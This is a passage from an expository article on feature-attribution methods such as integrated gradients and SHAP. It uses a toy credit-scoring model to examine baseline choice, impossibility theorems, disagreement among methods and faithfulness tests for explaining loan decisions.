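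Haug and colleagues tried most of these baselines on five tabular datasets, including 50,000 card transactions and 7,214 defendants' records from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, and found that none was best throughout. They replaced the features with the highest attributions with random noise and measured how much the model's performance fell. Averages over training cases did well, as did constant, blurred and Gaussian baselines. Uniform noise often did little better than a random control. It had done well in image tests by Sturmfels and colleagues, so results from photographs may not carry over to loan files. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), whose experiments included credit approvals, concludes that nobody can know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

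### Where the line goes

The path changes the attributions even when the baseline is fixed. From (0, 0, 0), the attributions are 0, 4 and 2 if utilisation rises from 0 to 1 before history does, and 4, 0 and 2 if history rises first. The total is 6 either way.

The axioms in the previous section favour the straight line, but they don't guarantee that every point on it is a possible record. Suppose a model uses income, debt and the ratio of debt to income. The baseline has an income of $20,000 and a debt of $10,000, a ratio of 0.5, while the applicant has an income of $100,000 and the same debt, a ratio of 0.1. Halfway along the line, income is $60,000, debt is $10,000 and the ratio is 0.3. But $10,000 divided by $60,000 is about 0.17, so nobody could have this record. The training data contained nothing like it, so training didn't constrain how the model behaves there. Integrated gradients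 still gives the gradients at that point the same weight as those at the applicant's own data.

The completeness check can't detect this, because strange behaviour in the middle of the line changes only how the total is divided among the features. Murphy and Shrestha demonstrated the effect by placing a small bump in an otherwise simple function of two features. They moved the bump in a circle around the baseline, always far from the input they were explaining. When it crossed the straight line between the baseline and the input, the attributions changed substantially. They call these effects "shadows".

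The line can also run through flat regions. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give an example with two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)

With (−1, −1) as the baseline and (0, 0) as the input, x₁ + x₂ − 2 rises from −4 to −2 along the line between them. Because it stays negative, the output and its gradients are 0 at every point, so both attributions are 0. Yet raising x₁ to 2.1 would make the output 0.1, so the model does depend on x₁.

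The input and the baseline have the same output, so there is no difference to explain. Pramanik and colleagues count the zero attributions as a failure of integrated gradients, but they are a failure only if someone reads them as meaning that the inputs don't matter. For a smooth or ordinary ReLU network, completeness means that the gradients can't all be zero along the line between the input and the baseline when their outputs differ.

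More often, the output is flat along only part of the path. In the image network that Sturmfels and colleagues examined, the output rose quickly near the black baseline and then levelled off, so most of the attribution came from images that were still nearly black. Murphy and Shrestha also found that attribution was concentrated early in the path when they averaged over 100 images.

Researchers have used alternatives to the straight-line path for years. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) change the least important pixels first, which keeps the path away from steep, noisy regions. According to Sarpong and Commey, this method no longer guarantees that interchangeable features get equal attributions. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes other methods that use a generative model to keep the path among realistic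 inputs. The explanation then depends on a second model, which also needs checking.

### Repairs from 2026

In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) choose random baselines along the straight line from the original baseline to the input and average the resulting attributions. The gradient at a point is included only when the random baseline falls before that point, so with uniform sampling its weight rises linearly from 0 at the original baseline to 1 at the input. Software can therefore compute the average in a single pass, with the same amount of computation as ordinary integrated gradients.

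Kamalov and colleagues tested the method on three simple functions, adding artificial noise to the gradients. The variance of the attributions fell to about a third, as their theory predicted, but this overstates the improvement because the attributions shrink too. For their linear function each attribution halves, and halving any quantity cuts its variance to a quarter. Because the variance fell only to a third, the attributions are noisier relative to their size. The method does better where gradients grow towards the input.

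It also doesn't satisfy ordinary completeness, because the attributions sum to the input's score minus the average score along the line. In the toy model, the baseline (0, 0, 0) gives attributions of 1.33, 1.33 and 1, and (0, 0.5, 0) gives 1.67, 0.67 and 1. History ranks above delinquency with the first baseline and below it with the second, so the ranking still depends on the user's choice of starting baseline.

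Murphy and Shrestha made a bigger change with their method, Reveal-IG. At the start of their path, each feature could have any value found in the training data. The range of likely values then narrows gradually around the applicant's own value, and each feature gets credit for the change in the model's average output as its range narrows. For tabular data, the method uses only values that real cases had, so it never has to score someone halfway between owning and not owning a home. Like SHAP, it works with tree models.

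On photographs, Reveal-IG came first or second on every reported measure. The results on three tabular datasets, none of them about credit, were more mixed. Its attributions were more stable than those of integrated gradients on all three, but KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, better predicted which features would raise or lower the output. Reveal-IG also draws each feature's value separately, so it can produce impossible combinations of income and debt ratio. On the bike-rental data it took about 1.5 seconds per explanation, compared with a few thousandths of a second for integrated gradients. The user must choose the distributions and how they narrow, instead of a baseline.

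*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* keeps the straight-line path but changes how the change in score at each step is divided among the features. Features with larger squared gradients get larger shares, and a temperature setting controls how even the shares are. Across eleven image networks, the attributions were on average about 47 times more stable than the next-best method's, with similar results on tests of faithfulness. The user still has to choose the baseline and the temperature.

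This method never gives a feature a share of zero, even if the model doesn't use it. That drawback would matter more to a lender than to someone studying photographs. If the toy model had a fourth input that it didn't use, such as sex, the method would give that input about 0.3 of the 6 points at the paper's usual temperature of 3, while ordinary integrated gradients would give it none.

Sarpong and Commey propose better reporting instead of a new algorithm. Their ten-item checklist includes the baseline, the path, the number of steps, any random seeds and known failure modes. They argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only when researchers omit the baseline or present the result as the only correct attribution. They don't test whether the checklist improves decisions, but it would at least let an auditor recompute a lender's figures with a different baseline. A lender that disclosed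 (0, 1, 0) would satisfy the item on baselines without having to justify comparing the applicant with a newcomer.

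## What attributions cannot tell about the model's behaviour

Even if a lender discloses its baseline and path, computes the attributions exactly and reports them honestly, they don't show how the model would score a slightly different applicant. An applicant who reads that utilisation added 4 points to the risk score will probably conclude that borrowing less would lower the score, but the attribution doesn't support that conclusion.

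This is easiest to see with a single feature. By completeness, its attribution must equal f(x) − f(x′), the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, so nothing else about the model can affect it. Consider three invented models that use only utilisation, u. The applicant has u = 0.8, the baseline is u = 0, and the lender denies credit above a score of 3, as before. Model A's score is 5u. Model B's score rises at 10 points per unit until u = 0.6, then falls at the same rate. Model C's score also rises at 10 points per unit, but levels off at u = 0.4.

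| Model | Score at 0.6 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 (the applicant) | Score at 0.9 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The applicant's score and attribution are the same under all three models, but the effect of changing utilisation differs. Under model A, the applicant could get the loan by cutting utilisation to 0.6. Under model B, the same cut would raise the score to 6, and the applicant would have to borrow more to get the loan. Under model C, neither change would make any difference.

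Adding features doesn't help. If a model adds up a separate function gᵢ of each feature, integrated gradients gives feature i the amount gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ), which is the one-feature problem again. The common version of SHAP that fills in absent features without regard to the known ones gives gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of gᵢ, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

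### A test that cannot beat guessing

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a formal version of this observation in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. An auditor sees the attributions for one applicant and must decide which of two ways the model behaves near that applicant, such as whether the score rises or falls as utilisation rises. The auditor can use any rule, including one that involves tossing a coin.

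The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it returns "falling" when the score is falling. This is the medical-testing term and is unrelated to the axiom of sensitivity. The rule's specificity is the probability that it returns "rising" when the score is rising. Each is a worst-case figure, calculated for the model with that behaviour on which the rule is least likely to be right. An auditor who ignores the attributions and answers "falling" 70 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

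The theorem applies to every attribution method that satisfies the axioms of completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. For any such method and any rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so in the worst case the auditor can't do better than someone who never looked.

To finish the proof, suppose that when the auditor sees an attribution of 4, the rule outputs "falling" with probability p. If the model is B, the rule is right with probability p, so the sensitivity is at most p. If the model is A, the rule is right with probability 1 − p, so the specificity is at most 1 − p. The two add up to at most 1.

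To show that a pair like A and B always exists, we take two fragments of a model, one for each behaviour, defined only near the applicant. We extend each fragment outwards, making it steeper or flatter along the way, until both have the same difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. In a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, we can do this for every feature in turn. All the attributions then match, so seeing the full list doesn't help the auditor tell the two behaviours apart.

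This construction depends on two assumptions. First, the possible models must be varied enough that their behaviour near the applicant does not determine their behaviour elsewhere. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces meet this condition, and so do ReLU networks. Second, the baseline, or at least some of the cases in a baseline distribution, must lie outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about, because otherwise there is nowhere to make the adjustment.

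This limit doesn't apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. Dividing a feature's attribution by the change in that feature gives its weight, which answers any question about direction. The limit also doesn't apply to very small changes if the auditor uses the plain gradient, which isn't complete. At u = 0.8 the gradients of the three models are 5, −10 and 0, which correctly separates them. Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to replace the plain gradient because it failed to account for the difference between an input and a baseline, but an applicant who wants to know what to do next has no particular interest in that difference.

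A lender can also rule out some of the awkward pairs by design. If it forces the score never to fall as utilisation rises, model B is impossible and the direction is known before anyone computes an attribution. But models A and C would both be allowed, so the applicant still couldn't tell whether borrowing less would help or do nothing.

### Do ordinary trained models behave this badly?

One objection is that a single pair of models is enough to prove a worst-case theorem, and a lender may never train anything like model B. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an article in a newsletter for practitioners, more generally criticizes "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until researchers have perfectly defined what the methods measure. The article accepts the criticisms of these methods, but mostly as guidance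 for future research.

Bilodeau and colleagues point out that neural networks easily meet the theorem's condition on variety, so it applies to ordinary models. But the theorem proves only that pairs of such models can have the same attributions and behave differently. It doesn't establish how often training produces a model from such a pair.

A small calculation gives a rough idea of how often the sign of an attribution could be wrong about the local direction. Suppose the line from the baseline to the applicant is divided into equal pieces, and the score's slope on each piece is drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. The attribution depends on the sum of the slopes, but the score's behaviour near the applicant depends only on the last one. With two pieces, their signs disagree 25 percent of the time, because the earlier slope has to be opposite in sign and larger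 in magnitude. The rate rises to about 35 percent with five pieces and 40 percent with ten, and approaches 50 percent as more are added.

Credit models aren't random in this way. More missed payments count against an applicant almost everywhere in the range, so neighbouring slopes will usually agree, and the error rate for a lender's model could be much lower than a quarter. The calculation can't show how much lower, but it suggests that errors are more of a concern for features whose effect changes direction, such as utilisation in a model where a little borrowing is better than none.

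*VARSHAP* (2025) accepts the theorem and traces the problem to the methods' dependence on distant parts of the model. Two models can give identical outputs for a patient and similar patients, yet get arbitrarily different attributions because their outputs differ for other patients. The paper proposes a more local attribution based on variance. This should help with questions about small changes, although someone has to decide how large a neighbourhood to use.

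### Asking the model directly

The alternative Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to define the question exactly, then run the model on the inputs that would answer it. For example, setting utilisation to 0.6 and computing the score shows whether this applicant would get the loan at that level. That single evaluation distinguishes all three models in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that repeated evaluations can outperform many more complicated attribution methods once the task is clearly defined.

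The number of evaluations depends on the question. Trying ten values of one feature takes ten evaluations, but trying every combination of ten values for ten features takes ten billion. Random sampling needs far fewer when the question is about a proportion, such as the share of nearby applicants whom the lender would approve. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 random evaluations are enough to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, however many features there are. Sampling is much worse at finding rare exceptions. If the decision differs for 1 percent of nearby applicants, 100 random evaluations have a 37 percent chance of missing all of them.

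A few hundred evaluations of a credit model take a bank little computation. An exact Shapley calculation with ten features needs more than that, so querying the model directly may take no more computation than an attribution. The bigger drawback of querying is that somebody has to choose the question in advance. An attribution seems to offer one answer that will serve everyone, while a query about lower credit utilisation doesn't help an applicant who wants to know about paying off a car loan.

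The question must also specify what happens to related features, such as the debt ratio when income rises, or the lender will test an impossible record. Applicants usually can't run the lender's model themselves, so they depend on the lender to ask the questions they would have asked.

### What the reader has to know already

Günther and colleagues start with what a person knows before receiving an explanation, which is the score and perhaps something about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree. Many models could still have produced that score. The explanation is informative if it narrows down how the model might score a random sample of other people. This is a weak requirement, because even a slight narrowing counts.

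Many explanations fail to clear it. A tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient of zero rules out only trees that have a split exactly at the applicant's values, which reveals nothing about anyone else's score. A gradient is also uninformative if the model is a linear function plus smooth wiggles, however small, because a tiny wiggle can have any slope at a single point. (Two queries a reasonable distance apart would reveal the overall slope quite well.)

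SHAP is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend on the average score and on the scores of people, real or imaginary, who share at least one exact feature value with that applicant. A deep enough tree can isolate all those people in very thin slices, and so produce the same SHAP values whatever scores it gives to a sample of others. This holds even for models that add up one function per feature, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. The same argument works for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more doesn't help.

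The proof assumes that the features vary continuously, so that two randomly chosen people almost never share an exact value. But in credit files, many applicants have exactly zero missed payments, and the thin-slice argument as it stands doesn't apply to such features.

Explanations are informative when the reader knows that the model is simple enough. For gradients, the reader needs only limits on how steep the score can be and how quickly its slope can change, and for SHAP, only a limit on the tree's depth. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest supplying such facts with the explanation.

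That is sensible advice, but a limit can be too loose to be useful. A boosted model of 300 trees, each three splits deep, is equivalent to a single tree at most 900 splits deep. The theorem covers such a tree, but its proof relies on samples of about 2⁹⁰⁰ people. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient, and they leave the question of how much information an explanation carries to future work.

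Their result for counterfactual explanations depends on whether the changed input is the closest one that reverses the decision. If it is just some input with a different decision, it is uninformative for complex models, because the model could still treat everyone around it differently. If it is guaranteed to be the closest, everyone nearer to the original input must receive the original decision. Under model B, the closest approved utilisation to 0.8 is 0.9, so the applicant can infer that the lender would deny everything between 0.7 and 0.9. Practical search procedures do not guarantee that the input they find is the closest.

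Günther and colleagues still consider local explanations a useful heuristic for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional false lead does little harm. This is close to the newsletter's position, and it seems right for developers. A false lead does more harm to a declined applicant, who has no model to check it against.

### Advice that has to jump

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers many questions, but only for complete and linear methods. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) considers only recourse, but its result applies to every attribution method, and also to counterfactual explanations if the change from the old input to the new one counts as an attribution.

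For some models, no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust, though both properties seem reasonable to ask for. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person could reach a good enough outcome by a change within their means, the attributions point towards such a change. It is robust if it is continuous, so that the explanation doesn't jump when the person's features change slightly.

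Model B, which approves applicants with a utilisation of 0.3 or less, or 0.9 or more, is one of them. Suppose nobody can change their utilisation by more than 0.35. Declined applicants below 0.55 can then succeed only by lowering their utilisation, those above 0.65 only by raising it, and those in between by doing either. The attribution must therefore be negative below 0.55 and positive above 0.65. If it is continuous, it has to pass through zero somewhere between the two, and an applicant at that point gets no direction even though both changes would work. Fokkema and colleagues make the same argument with the function x², and prove that a continuous model with this problem exists for practically any way of measuring what the person wants from the model's output.

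Integrated gradients is continuous by design, so it must fail to provide recourse for some models. Fokkema and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. One rejected picture would have been accepted with a darker background. But each method they tried gave every pixel the same value, which at most suggests making the whole picture lighter or darker, and that doesn't change the contrast. The value was zero for integrated gradients and slightly negative for SHAP. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, gave zero in one version and a large positive value in another.

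Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse, which is surely right for a declined applicant. They also suggest offering several options, so that people in the middle of model B would hear about both. The conflict disappears if people can change any feature and the set of approved inputs is convex, meaning that everyone on the line between two approved applicants is also approved. The closest approved input is then unique and changes smoothly as the applicant's features change.

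Linear models satisfy this convexity condition, but interactions can easily break it. In the toy model R = 4uh + 2d, applicants at (1, 0.75, 0) and (0.75, 1, 0) both score exactly 3 and get the loan, while someone halfway between them scores 3.06 and doesn't. Convexity is sufficient to rule out the problem but not necessary, so the toy model loses the guarantee but may not have the problem.

### Ranking features that move together

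Many users of attributions want only a ranking of the features. To get one for the whole model, they average each feature's absolute SHAP values over many people, and typically drop the features with small averages, according to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025). A feature is safe to drop if it does not affect the scores of people who could occur in the data.

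Correlated features make such averages hard to interpret. Even if two features are always equal in real records, SHAP uses the model's scores for imaginary people for whom they differ. Changing those scores changes the SHAP values without changing any real person's score. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is completely uninformative in a simple case of this kind.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that retraining causes a further problem. They consider collinear features, meaning features that are strongly correlated, and ask three things of a ranking:

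- It should be faithful, placing one feature above another whenever the model gives it more importance.
- It should be stable, staying the same when the lender retrains the model.
- It should be complete, which here means that it ranks every pair of features without ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the score.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two training runs can produce models that put the same two features in opposite orders of importance. Suppose one model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. Stability requires the same order for both models, but faithfulness to the second model requires the reverse. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Their account of earlier work is less reliable.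 They summarise the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients has both.

Caraker and colleagues found that feature rankings were unstable under retraining in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. For two interchangeable features, either order is equally likely, and in one breast cancer dataset a pair swapped places 48 percent of the time. Their theory overestimated the imbalance within a single model. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that boosted trees will use whichever feature they pick first 5.26 times as often as the other, but in simulations the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees.

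Caraker and colleagues apply this to lending, where they put the typical correlation between income and debt ratio at about 0.7 to 0.85. They write that over 20 retrainings, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and debt ratio first the other half, which makes the reason in a compliance report "a coin flip". This somewhat overstates the problem. Income and debt ratio aren't interchangeable, so one may well rank first most of the time. The theorem also concerns importance across the whole model, not the attributions for one applicant. And a lender that declines someone has used one particular model, for which a faithful and complete ranking can exist. The instability matters when the lender retrains the model and an identical applicant gets a different main reason the following month.

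DASH brings the rate of reversals below 1 percent by training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP values. Interchangeable features then get tied scores. The average describes the training procedure well, and a developer deciding which data to collect might prefer it. But it is the wrong explanation for a declined applicant, because only one of the models made the decision, and that model may have relied much more on income than on the debt ratio.

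## Why explanation methods disagree and how faithfulness is tested

Even when only one model made the decision, someone has to choose a method for explaining it, and the choice often changes which feature comes first. Take a second applicant to the toy lender, who has borrowed to the limit (u = 1), has a file of middling age (h = 0.5) and has a fairly serious record of missed payments (d = 0.8). The score is 3.6, so the lender says no. Here are the results of three simple methods, with (0, 0, 0) as the baseline:

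| Method | Utilisation | Shortness of history | Delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Drop in score when one feature is reset to 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |

The gradient ranks shortness of history first, integrated gradients ranks delinquency first, and resetting ranks delinquency last. All three calculations are correct. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, integrated gradients divides the 3.6-point difference between the applicant and the baseline among the features, and resetting measures the effect of one large change. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only when the methods share a baseline, a path and a way of handling absent features. Otherwise the methods compute different quantities, and there is no reason to expect their rankings to match. That is a good defence of the methods, but it doesn't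 help an applicant whose letter gives one main reason without identifying the quantity the lender computed.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all ignored differences in the raw numbers, which are on different scales. They were bothered when the methods picked different top features, ranked them in a different order or gave them different signs. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

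Krishna and colleagues then applied six explanation methods to models trained on COMPAS data, with records of 4,937 defendants, and German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. They compared the methods' feature rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants. Integrated gradients consistently disagreed with the plain gradient but agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input. This agreement is expected because, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients is the input multiplied by an average gradient. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven.

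They also showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. KernelSHAP was the most popular choice, picked in two-thirds of the disagreements involving it. About a third of participants' reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide for an auditor because a faithful explanation of an absurd model should seem wrong. Of the 14 participants who had seen such disagreements at work, 12 either relied on a personal rule of thumb or had no way of resolving them.

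A more recent comparison on credit data found the same pattern. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) explained 100 predictions of a credit-risk model with SHAP and with LIME, then ranked the features by each method. Eight features appeared in both top tens, but two random lists of ten from the model's 17 features would share about six. The two methods agreed only weakly on the order of the shared features, and LIME's top feature, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP.

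*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, to a degree the developer controls. A lender might then face fewer questions about conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and still give the applicant a misleading answer.

### Running the same method again

A single method can give different explanations for the same prediction. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same model and applicant. In their opening example, from the German Credit dataset, the model predicts a bad outcome with high confidence. The top three features in one run were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run, they were savings, current account status and credit history.

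The difference came from sampling. Hwang and colleagues filled in absent features from 100 randomly chosen reference cases, a number common in SHAP's tutorials, and often had to sample the combinations of features too. The top features could change between runs even when the overall differences looked small. A lender could fix the random seed so that every rerun gave the same list, but a different seed might have given a different list. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that simply rerunning LIME altered its feature rankings more than the change in data format that the study set out to measure.

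Many lenders can avoid this problem. The exact SHAP algorithm for trees does not sample combinations, so it gives the same result every time for a fixed set of reference cases. Integrated gradients is also repeatable when the user fixes the baseline and the number of steps.

### Retraining the model

Caraker and colleagues found that retraining a model often reorders the features, and exact methods don't prevent this. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models on the records of 30,000 credit-card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models performed almost equally well, ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter between 77.4 and 78.1 percent of the time. For each model, they ranked the 79 features by total absolute SHAP value across all the accounts.

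They measured agreement among the 100 rankings with Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of rankings and n the number of features. S is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's total rank across all the models and the average total. If every model ranks the features identically, the totals are as spread out as possible and W is 1. If the rankings have nothing in common, the totals are nearly equal and W is close to 0. Lin and Wang got a W of 0.9775.

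The highest and lowest ranks changed little across the 100 models. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four, and a two-month payment delay in the latest month came second in 93. An eight-month delay in the earliest month came last in all 100. The middle ranks varied much more. One feature, which recorded whether the customer was using revolving credit in August, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

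A value of 0.9775 is less reassuring than it sounds for someone who has to list the main reasons for a refusal. W covers all 79 features, and some of the stability at the bottom of the ranking is trivial. For example, only two of the 30,000 accounts had the eight-month delay, so that feature's total could hardly have been large. Near the top, the amount of the latest payment ranged from third to seventh, and a list of the four most important features would have included it for 78 of the 100 models. The rankings also cover the whole portfolio, and the study doesn't measure how much the reasons for a single customer moved.

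Changing the type of model has a larger effect. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree model and a linear model (logistic regression) on 24 datasets, then compared SHAP rankings between pairs of models, using only cases where all five made the same prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons, and the top-three features differed in 76.8 percent. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom boosted trees and logistic regression both classed as high-risk, SHAP ranked prior convictions first for the boosted trees and age first for the logistic regression.

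In this study, "the same prediction" means only the same yes or no, so two models could agree on a defendant and still give quite different scores. The study also used different versions of SHAP for the trees and the linear model, which may account for some of the gap. Its claim to have ruled out the effects of retraining is weak. Boosted trees retrained with new seeds gave identical rankings, but probably because the default settings leave nothing for the seed to change. In Lin and Wang's work, new seeds did change the rankings. Still, a defendant who wants to know whether age or past convictions mattered more would get an answer that depended on which model the developer chose.

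### Checking an explanation against the model

A faithfulness test is meant to settle disagreements between explanations of a fixed model. For example, the gradient gives a short credit history as the main reason for the second applicant's score, while integrated gradients gives delinquency.

One test deletes the feature an explanation names by resetting it to its baseline value, then records how far the score falls. An explanation counts as more faithful if the fall is larger. Resetting history lowers the score from 3.6 to 1.6, while resetting delinquency lowers it only to 2, so the explanation that names history is more faithful by this test.

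Another test keeps the feature that an explanation names and resets all the others. On this test, an explanation is better if keeping its feature preserves more of the score. The explanation that names delinquency does better than the one that names history, because delinquency alone gives a score of 1.6. History alone gives 0, since the term 4uh is zero when either of its features is zero.

A tester can also treat the attributions as predictions and measure their errors. Resetting the three features one at a time lowers the score by 2, 2 and 1.6. The gradient multiplied by the size of each change predicts all three drops exactly, whereas integrated gradients predicts 1, 1 and 1.6. But resetting utilisation and history together lowers the score by 2, which integrated gradients predicts correctly, while the gradient predicts 4. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on which changes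 the tester tries. All three tests also rely on altered records, the problem that led Sundararajan and colleagues to start from axioms instead.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues altered the model instead of the input. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step they recomputed the explanation and compared it with the original. An explanation that barely changes can't depend on what the network has learned, so it is useless for debugging. They also trained networks to memorise shuffled labels and compared those networks' explanations with the originals.

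Integrated gradients gave mixed results. For a picture of a bird, the attributions still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But when Adebayo and colleagues included the signs of the attributions, the rank correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a correlation close to zero after only the last layer was randomised.

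The outline survives because every attribution is multiplied by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero attribution whatever the weights are, and a bright pixel tends to get a large positive or negative one. Similarly, in a loan application, features far from their baseline values tend to get large attributions even if the weights are random, so a plausible list of the applicant's worst features is weak evidence that the model relied on them. SHAP can mislead in a similar way. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained one classifier on real breast-cancer diagnoses and another on random labels, and found the SHAP explanations of the two hard to tell apart.

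Weight randomisation has its own weaknesses. Explanations from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through a network, hardly changed in the 2018 tests even when all the weights were random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the method passes the test if the images contain several objects and only one determines the label, so the earlier failure depended partly on the choice of task. Passing shows only that an explanation depends on the weights, and the explanation could still describe the model wrongly.

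### Opposite verdicts on the same explanations

The conflict between deleting and keeping is not a quirk of the toy model. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the deletion, keep-only and forecasting tests can each contradict either of the others. Their example has four features that are either on or off and an input that scores 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They apply the tests to three possible explanations, taking the two features with the highest attributions as the named ones:

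| Attributions to the four features | Forecast error (lower is better) | Score lost by keeping only the top two (lower is better) | Score lost by deleting the top two (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test ranks a different explanation first. The model isn't an odd one, since switching a feature on never lowers its score.

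Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests can disagree without two of them being wrong, because a list of features can be read as different claims about the model. It can mean that the score depended on those features, which is tested by deleting them, or that they were enough to support the score, which is tested by keeping only those features. Whoever picks a test must therefore justify it by how the explanation will be used, including any rules about what it has to disclose and the purpose of those rules.

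This seems right for the second loan applicant. Someone looking for errors in the file wants to know which entry would lower the score most if it were wrong, and deletion shows this. To find out whether missed payments alone would have led to a refusal, the lender should keep only delinquency. The score is then 1.6, well below the threshold of 3, so they would not have. The argument helps less when an explanation has several uses. When Shanklin and colleagues apply it to American credit notices, the purposes of the notice settle only some of the choices. Their framework also leaves out tests that alter the model, such as weight randomisation.

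### When the explainer has something to lose

A developer with two conflicting explanations can investigate both. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context, where the people giving and receiving the explanation want the same thing. A loan refusal is usually what they call an adversarial context, because the applicant may want to contest the decision and the bank would prefer an explanation that gives no grounds for doing so.

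In that situation, whoever chooses the method can also choose the reasons. The toy lender could cite integrated gradients to tell the second applicant that the main reason was missed payments, or cite the gradient to say it was a short history. It could support the first answer with the keep-only faithfulness test and the second with the deletion test. Every figure would be correct, and an outside expert who repeated the calculation would get the same result.

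Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom a provider has in practice to choose an explanation. They applied four methods to one prediction by a boosted-tree model of income and got four clearly different explanations. The provider also chooses each method's settings, the reference cases and the model itself. In a simple example with two groups of people, changing the reference cases from one group to everybody moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (an average of many trees) agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. Providers can manipulate explanations deliberately, but Bordt and colleagues argue that they don't need to, because the ordinary choices are all defensible.

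Their experiments show that this freedom exists, but not that lenders exploit it. They conclude that in adversarial contexts these explanations are "either trivial or harmful", which probably goes too far. Shanklin and colleagues' argument would allow a regulator to fix the method, the baseline and the test in advance, leaving the lender fewer ways to pick a convenient reason. The lender would still choose the model, though, and Thackshanaramana's results suggest that this choice matters a good deal.

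Bordt and colleagues would rather an outside examiner ignored the lender's explanations and queried the model directly, for instance by running it on the examiner's own set of applicants to look for discrimination. Bilodeau and colleagues give similar advice based on their impossibility theorems. An examiner needs access to the model to check an explanation anyway, and can use that access to examine the decision itself. It is less clear what such queries can establish in law, which Bordt and colleagues leave to further research.

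## How a counterfactual explanation is found

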